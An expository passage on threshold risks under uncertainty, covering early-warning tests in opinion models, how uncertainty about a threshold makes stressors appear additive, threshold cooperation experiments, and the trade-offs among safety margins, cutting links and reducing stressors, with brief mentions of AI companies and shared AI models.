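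Warning signs would be easiest to test for first in groups of agents. In the opinion experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, a group settles where m = tanh[β(m + h)]. If opinions move toward that balance at a steady pace, a small disturbance should fade at a rate proportional to 1 − β(1 − m²), which is zero at the boundary where a settled state disappears. Researchers could change a few agents' opinions, time the group's return, and check whether it takes longer near the boundary. They could repeat this hundreds of times and include the groups that never tip, which would avoid the selection error.

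Repair times are harder to interpret. A flaw that nobody has fixed has no repair time yet, so the average for completed repairs can stay low while the backlog grows. The age of all open reports would be a better measure. Shorter disclosure deadlines, such as the ones Anthropic introduced in November 2026, could also change the figures even if maintainers are just as overloaded as before.

Records of corrected false stories have the same gaps as other incident records. Better detection tools could also raise the average time to correction even as the response improves. Researchers should therefore follow a fixed set of projects or news outlets and note every change in how they collect the data.

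### A threshold of unknown location

If there is no reliable warning, officials have to act on a guess about where the threshold lies. If they think it is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10 units of stress, each unit adds 10 percentage points to the chance of crossing it. The risk is then proportional to the stress, however sharp the threshold is, as with the lakes whose limits were unknown.

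This changes how two stressors combine. In every row of the table, the total starts at zero, each stressor adds 3 units, and the threshold averages 5.

| Belief about the threshold | Chance of crossing with one stressor | Sum predicted by the additive rule | Chance with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 1 | 2% | 5% | 84% |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 2 | 16% | 31% | 69% |
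| Equally likely from 0 to 10 | 30% | 60% | 60% |

If officials know the threshold is 5, the stressors are harmless alone and disastrous together. If they think every value between 0 and 10 is equally likely, the two risks add. If their belief is bell-shaped, the interaction returns, and it is stronger the more precisely they know the threshold. So when an analyst finds that two risks add, the result may reflect the analyst's uncertainty about the threshold rather than how the system behaves.

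Surviving so far is less reassuring than it seems. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10 and a society has reached 5 without crossing it, the threshold must lie between 5 and 10. The next unit then carries a 20% risk of crossing it, compared with 10% for the first unit. If the society reaches 8 safely, the risk for the next unit is 50%. This calculation also assumes that people would notice a crossing at once, but a slow system can look normal for a while after passing its tipping point.

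### Cooperation under uncertainty

Not knowing the threshold also makes it harder to cooperate. In experiments published in 2012 and 2014, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg gave groups of ten people money that they could keep or contribute to a common effort. If the total fell short of a threshold, everyone lost money. Groups that knew the threshold was 150 usually reached it. When it could lie anywhere from 100 to 200, people contributed much less and groups almost always fell short. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

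A simplified version of the game shows why. Suppose contributing one unit costs a player 1, and each player loses 15 if the group misses the threshold. If the group is exactly on course for a known threshold, a player who holds back one unit saves 1 and loses 15. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere across a range of 100, holding back one unit raises the chance of missing it by only 1 percentage point. The player then saves 1 and loses 0.15 on average, so holding back is the better choice for that player. But the ten players together lose 1.5 on average, which is more than the 1 saved.

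In this version, holding back is no longer worthwhile once the range is narrower than 15. The 2014 experiments showed a similar dividing line, with groups often succeeding when the range was narrow enough and almost always failing when it was wider. Research that narrows a range from 100 to 50 might therefore change nobody's behaviour, while narrowing it further could change behaviour a great deal.

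Unlike Barrett and Dannenberg's players, who were strangers in a laboratory, governments and AI companies can sign agreements, inspect one another and punish violations. But they know far less about the threshold than the players did, since nobody has shown that one exists. An agreed limit on something measurable, such as how long a serious flaw may stay unrepaired, would give each of them a definite target. It would help only if they faced a penalty for missing it, because the real threshold would remain just as uncertain.

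### Margins, links and stressors

A safety margin keeps the stress well below the level at which trouble is likely. It is most valuable when the threshold is roughly known. If the threshold has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, lowering the stress from 4 to 3 cuts the chance of crossing it from 16% to 2%, and lowering the stress again to 2 removes only about 2 more percentage points. If the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 10, each unit of reduction cuts the chance by 10 points, so there is no obvious place to stop. A margin also protects against sudden stressors if it is large enough. At c = 0, the system can absorb a sudden stressor of 0.3 but not one of 0.5.

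Margins cost money even in quiet years, because spare staff still need salaries. They are easiest to justify where someone can measure the limit, as with a security team's workload or the reserve of reactive power that could have prevented the Iberian blackout.

Cutting links between systems helps mainly when failures spread easily. If each failure causes 1.15 more on average, some cascades never stop by themselves. Removing a quarter of the links lowers that average to 0.86, and the average cascade ends after about seven failures. If each failure causes only 0.5 more, the same cut reduces the average cascade from 2 failures to 1.6. That reduction may not be worth losing the links, which also let banks share losses and hospitals send patients to one another. Cutting links does little when failures have a common cause, such as several companies relying on the same faulty AI model.

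Reducing whichever stressor officials can act on requires the least knowledge. In the Amazon, Abrams and colleagues note, local laws against deforestation could make the forest more resilient even if the world fails to limit warming. In the equation, too, reducing either stressor by 0.1 lowers c by the same amount, so officials can start with the cheaper one. Fewer break-ins or false stories would be worth having even if there were no threshold, unlike an idle reserve or a severed link.

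Reducing stressors is therefore the best default while the threshold is unknown. It can be combined with adding margins where limits are measurable and cutting links where there is evidence that failures spread. Reducing a stressor can still do harm if it was limiting another one, as the internet outage limited the flood of false news.
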